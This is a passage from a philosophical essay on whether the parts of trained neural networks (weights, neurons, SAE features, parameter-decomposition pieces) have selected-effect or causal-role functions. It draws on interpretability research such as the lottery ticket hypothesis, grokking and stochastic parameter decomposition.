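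The fur connection survives by itself but disappears when the snout connection is present, much as the covered eye loses its connections only when the other eye is active. The limited resource is the remaining error, and once the snout connection accounts for the dog, nothing maintains the fur connection. Garson doesn't describe error as a resource, but the example seems to fit his definition. The two connections are of the same type, they exist together, and one is retained over the other because of what it does.

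*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes training in large networks in similar terms. The random starting weights supply abundant variation, and gradient descent amplifies the patterns that reduce the error and diminishes the rest. The best-known evidence for something like this is Frankle and Carbin's work on the *lottery ticket hypothesis* (2019). They trained an image classifier, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained the network again. Subnetworks with a fifth of the weights or fewer often learned as well as the full network. They did worse with new random starting values, so their success depended partly on the values they started with.

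However, Frankle and Carbin removed the other weights themselves. Their experiment shows that some subnetworks had an advantage, not that training eliminated the others.

The transformer trained on modular addition is a better case. It first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. In Goldstein and Levinstein's retelling, it later learned the general algorithm and then removed the parts that had memorized answers. Training used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight lasts only if updates that reduce the error keep restoring it. After the general algorithm had taken over, very little error was left to maintain the memorized answers. This is differential retention during training, and the fact that the surviving weights also compute sums for new pairs helps explain why they are there.

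The individuals in this population are hard to identify, though. A kitten's synapses are separate objects, but subnetworks overlap, and a single weight belongs to very many of them. Researchers pick out the competing subnetworks after they know which ones won, and dividing the network differently would give different competitors.

*Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (2023) raises a different objection to Garson, that retention explains only how one individual persisted, not how a trait spread through a population. It therefore treats persistence functions as marginal cases. Failing to explain how a trait spread seems a real loss in biology, but it matters less for neural networks, because interpretability researchers usually want to know why a particular part is in a particular network.

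### Models that developers choose

Developers have populations of whole models, because they train several with different settings and keep the best. These models share a limited supply of computing time. In animals, selection among organisms gives hearts a function because every animal in the population has a heart and some hearts work better than others. Two models trained from different random starts have no shared neuron in this sense, since neuron 12 in one is no more closely related to neuron 12 in the other than to any other neuron there. But the models share an architecture, so choices among them could give functions to attention heads as a design, though not to an individual head such as the one that moves names in GPT-2 small.

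In fine-tuning, by contrast, a developer copies a finished model, trains each copy further in a different way and releases one of them. Neuron 12 in each copy descends from the same neuron, so even Millikan's requirement seems to be satisfied. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats fine-tuning as a further process that determines which of a model's dispositions survive.

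Fine-tuning could also change a part's function. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares the change in what language models are for to the history of Play-Doh, which manufacturers first sold as a wallpaper cleaner and which became a toy because children played with it. Similarly, fine-tuning could give a neuron that once helped to predict web text a role in answering questions. The old and new functions might even conflict. Garson accepts this possibility in brains, where evolution may have given the reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, and a person's own history may have given it the function of pursuing cocaine.

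### What rotation leaves undecided

Some facts about a network can't have a selected-effect explanation because they never affected the loss. One is which way the axes of a hidden layer point if the layer has no nonlinearity. For any rotation R, replacing the layer's input weights W with RW and its output weights V with VRᵀ leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If one training run starts from W and V and another starts from RW and VRᵀ, plain gradient descent keeps the second an exact rotated copy of the first, because the gradient for RW is R times the gradient for W. The two runs therefore have the same outputs and the same loss at every step. Common ways of choosing random starting weights make the rotated start just as likely as the original one.

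For every training history in which a concept is represented along one neuron's axis, there is an equally likely and equally successful history in which it is spread over many neurons. Alignment with the axes made no difference to the loss, so it can't explain why any weight was retained. The angles between directions, however, can affect the loss. When three features are arranged as a triangle in two dimensions, the loss depends on the 120° angles between them but not on which way the triangle points. If selection explains anything in this case, it explains the arrangement of the features and not the activity of either neuron.

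A nonlinearity applied to each coordinate breaks the tie between neurons and other directions. Clipping the toy dog network along its diagonals changed its scores, which affects the loss, so training can favour weights because of what they do at a particular neuron. It still can't favour one neuron over another for the same job, since swapping neurons 5 and 9 along with all their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Selection could explain why a network has a curve detector, but the detector is neuron 5 only because of the random start. Garson similarly suspects that selection explains why stripes are common among zebras but not why one particular zebra has them.

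Two common training choices also make the choice of axes matter. A penalty on the absolute size of activations favours a feature on one axis, because the absolute values of (1, 0) sum to 1, while those of the same vector turned by 45° sum to about 1.41. The optimizer Adam rescales the update for each weight separately, which plain gradient descent does not do. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally concluded in 2023 that this rescaling explains why some coordinates of the residual stream are unusually large in real transformers. If they are right, those coordinates stand out because of how Adam updates the weights, even if standing out never lowered the loss.

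### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a thing from selection *for* one of its properties. His example is a child's toy in which balls fall through holes that get smaller at each level. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of them are green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small.

A neuron's responses could differ in the same way. Suppose a neuron responds to cats and cars, and its output raises the score for "cat". In one training step, ninety cat pictures each raise the output weight by 0.002 and ten car pictures each lower it by 0.002, for a net increase of 0.16. Training has strengthened the connection because the neuron responds to cats. Its response to cars was slightly harmful and persisted as a by-product, like the heaviness of the polar bear's coat.

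Researchers could in principle do this accounting for a real network, because each update is a sum of contributions from separate training examples and they can rerun the training, which biologists can't do for the ancestors of polar bears. But even this evidence can't distinguish two properties that always occur together. If every training picture with fur also shows a tail, the fur weight and the tail weight in the dog network receive identical updates, and the training history gives no reason to prefer "detects fur" over "detects tails". Jerry Fodor raised this objection to selection-based theories of meaning, using the example of frogs that snap at flies. In the frogs' past, flies and small dark moving things were the same targets.

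The training signal can still favor some descriptions of a function over others. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a hypothetical network, SmartCredit, that learns to match the credit scores human assessors gave in millions of old cases. The bank tells its customer that the score represents how creditworthy she is. But training rewarded agreement with the assessors even where they were wrong, and never checked the network's scores against whether people repaid their loans. SmartCredit's history therefore supports "predicts the assessor's score" better than "measures creditworthiness" as a description of its function.

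### Neurons that share by accident

The distinction also separates two kinds of polysemantic neuron. In the triangle, sharing dimensions lowered the average loss when features were rare, so training favoured the sharing itself. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a neuron can also come to represent several features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, which they called incidental polysemanticity.

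They studied small autoencoders with at least as many hidden neurons as features, and found that a penalty on activity was one cause. Suppose a feature starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two neurons. The penalty lowers both by the same amount, say to 0.7 and 0.5, while the need to reconstruct the feature pulls the weight vector back to length 1, which gives about 0.81 and 0.58. After more steps like this, the first neuron, which started with the larger weight, carries the whole feature and the second carries none. This is another good candidate for competition inside a network, because the two neurons' weights in effect share a fixed length.

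The competition between neurons is separate for each feature, so two features can end up on the same neuron by chance. If 100 features were each assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, we would expect about five pairs to share a neuron. Two features can keep sharing a neuron if their weights have opposite signs. The neuron's activity is then +1 for one feature and −1 for the other, and a ReLU at each output removes the signal from the wrong feature.

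On Cummins's theory, this neuron has the function of carrying both features, since an analysis of how the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs has to mention both. On the selected-effect theory, it may have two separate functions, carrying feature 1 and carrying feature 2, because training kept each weight for what it did. But it has no function of combining them, because the combination never lowered the loss. When both features are active, they cancel and cause an error. A researcher who looked only at the finished network would see a neuron with two meanings both here and in the triangle, and could not tell in which case training had favoured the sharing.

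### Whether a dictionary feature can inherit a history

An SAE learns its features after the model has been trained, so the features had no effect on the model's training. They do have their own history, because the SAE's training favoured features that reconstruct activations with only a few active at once. This explains absorption rather well. The feature for words that start with S does not activate on "short" because staying inactive there lowers the SAE's loss, although it does nothing for the language model.

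The direction that a feature picks out may still have played a role in training. If training retained certain weights because they wrote to a direction that later weights read, then those weights have functions that involve the direction, whether or not anyone has trained an SAE. The dictionary feature then labels a direction that training had already singled out.

Millikan's theory also allows new things to inherit functions. Her example is a chameleon that produces a colour pattern no chameleon has ever had. Selection can't have favoured that pattern, but it did favour the mechanism that rearranges pigment, which does its job by producing patterns. The new pattern therefore has a *derived* function of camouflage. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends derived functions for new traits. If a language model's weights have functions,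 the activations they produce on a sentence nobody has written before could have derived functions in the same way.

Garson accepts derived functions but says it can be unclear which mechanism a brain structure derives its function from. The area of the brain that recognizes written words, for example, could derive its function from a mechanism for recognizing shapes, communicating or tracking correlations. In an artificial network, researchers can at least compute exactly which weights produced an activation.

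But the SAE is not part of the model and the model's weights did not produce it, so a dictionary element doesn't inherit a selected-effect function just by reconstructing activations well. Training history also gives no reason to prefer one of two dictionaries that divide the same plane differently. If later layers use the whole plane and no direction in it is special, then training selected the plane as a whole, and its history gives no more reason to assign a function to "north" than to "northeast".

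### Dividing the weights

Training changes a network's weights, whereas activations last only while the network processes an input. If anything inside a network has selected-effect functions, the weights are a natural place to look for them. Parameter decomposition divides the weights into parts, which could be better candidates for having functions than neurons are.

The first method to do this by ablation was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a method that cost less and was less sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then adapted this to a small language model. Both recent methods write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

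W ≈ Σ u v^T

Each piece multiplies the activation vector x to give (v · x)u. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) interprets this as reading one direction, v, and writing another, u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can handle features in superposition. The training procedure for the decomposition has four aims:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
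- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- The output stays the same whichever combination of the unneeded pieces the researchers remove, fully or in part.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third aim is to guard against pieces that cancel each other out. Removing only one of them has an effect, so both count as needed, even though removing both changes nothing. The 2025 method tests random combinations of removals, and the 2026 method also searches for the combination that does the most damage.

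The neuron with input weights (1, 1) for cats and cars shows why the fourth aim is necessary. We can keep its weights as one piece or split them into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Either way, the network needs exactly one piece per picture, so the second aim doesn't favour splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times the network needs a piece. In its simplest form, the penalty for a piece needed n times is n log₂(1 + n). With 50 cats and 50 cars, the total penalty is 100 log₂ 101, or about 666, for the single piece and 2 × 50 log₂ 51, or about 567, for the two pieces. The penalty therefore favours splitting the weights into a cat piece and a car piece.

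In toy models where researchers know the correct decomposition, these methods can recover it even with superposition. In the triangle example, the weight matrix has two rows and three columns, one column for each feature. It splits naturally into three matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero, and none of these pieces corresponds to a neuron. When only feature 1 is active, the other two pieces multiply zeros, so removing them has no effect.

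Bushnaq and colleagues applied the 2026 method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 pieces that the model used, of which it needed 205 on average per token. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, so individual heads are often not good bearers of functions if these pieces are. Many pieces were easy to interpret. The researchers also edited weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

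The pieces don't yet fully account for even this small model. With all of them in place, the model built from them predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training computation. When the researchers randomly reduced the unneeded pieces, the figure fell to 27%, and in stricter versions of the test it fell to between 8% and 12%. The pieces withstood a short search for damaging removals but failed badly under a longer one, with the divergence from the original model rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, but the pieces they call unneeded can clearly affect the output. Some pieces also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activity they read was positive or negative.

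The four aims concern which parts of the finished weights the network needs now, which is a causal-role question. None of them covers how the weights came about. A piece would also have a selected-effect function if training kept it because of what it did, but that would need a separate test. One such test would be to save the weights at many points in training, measure how much of the piece is present at each, and check whether it grew because of the examples that its label describes.

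### Where the two theories part

The theories agree most about weights, and about neurons with their own nonlinearity, provided that a part's current effect is also the effect that kept it there. They can disagree even about weights. Midway through its training, the modular addition network had switched to a general algorithm but still had some memorizing weights. Training had produced these weights because they stored answers, but the network no longer needed them for that. A selected-effect theorist could say that storing those answers was still their function, at least for a while, whereas an analysis of how the network adds would leave them out.

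Weights that a researcher has just written by hand can have a clear causal role in predicting emotions, but they have no history of selection in training. Their function would have to come from the researcher's intention, which belongs to a different theory of function. Directions in the residual stream are somewhere in between. Cummins's theory can assign them functions directly, but the selected-effect theory can do so only through the weights that read and write them.

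Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in *Functions: Consensus without Unity* (1993) that biologists need both concepts of function, because they sometimes use the word to explain why a trait is there and sometimes to explain what it contributes to a system. Garson accepts this kind of pluralism, but he wants his own theory to replace the older selected-effect theory.

Pluralism fits interpretability research well, since most interpretability experiments change a trained network and so test causal roles. Those experiments can support the claim that a head copies names, but not that it is there because it copies names, or that it is defective when it stops copying them after fine-tuning. The head may have broken, or fine-tuning may have given it another function, and we could find out which only from the history of its weights.
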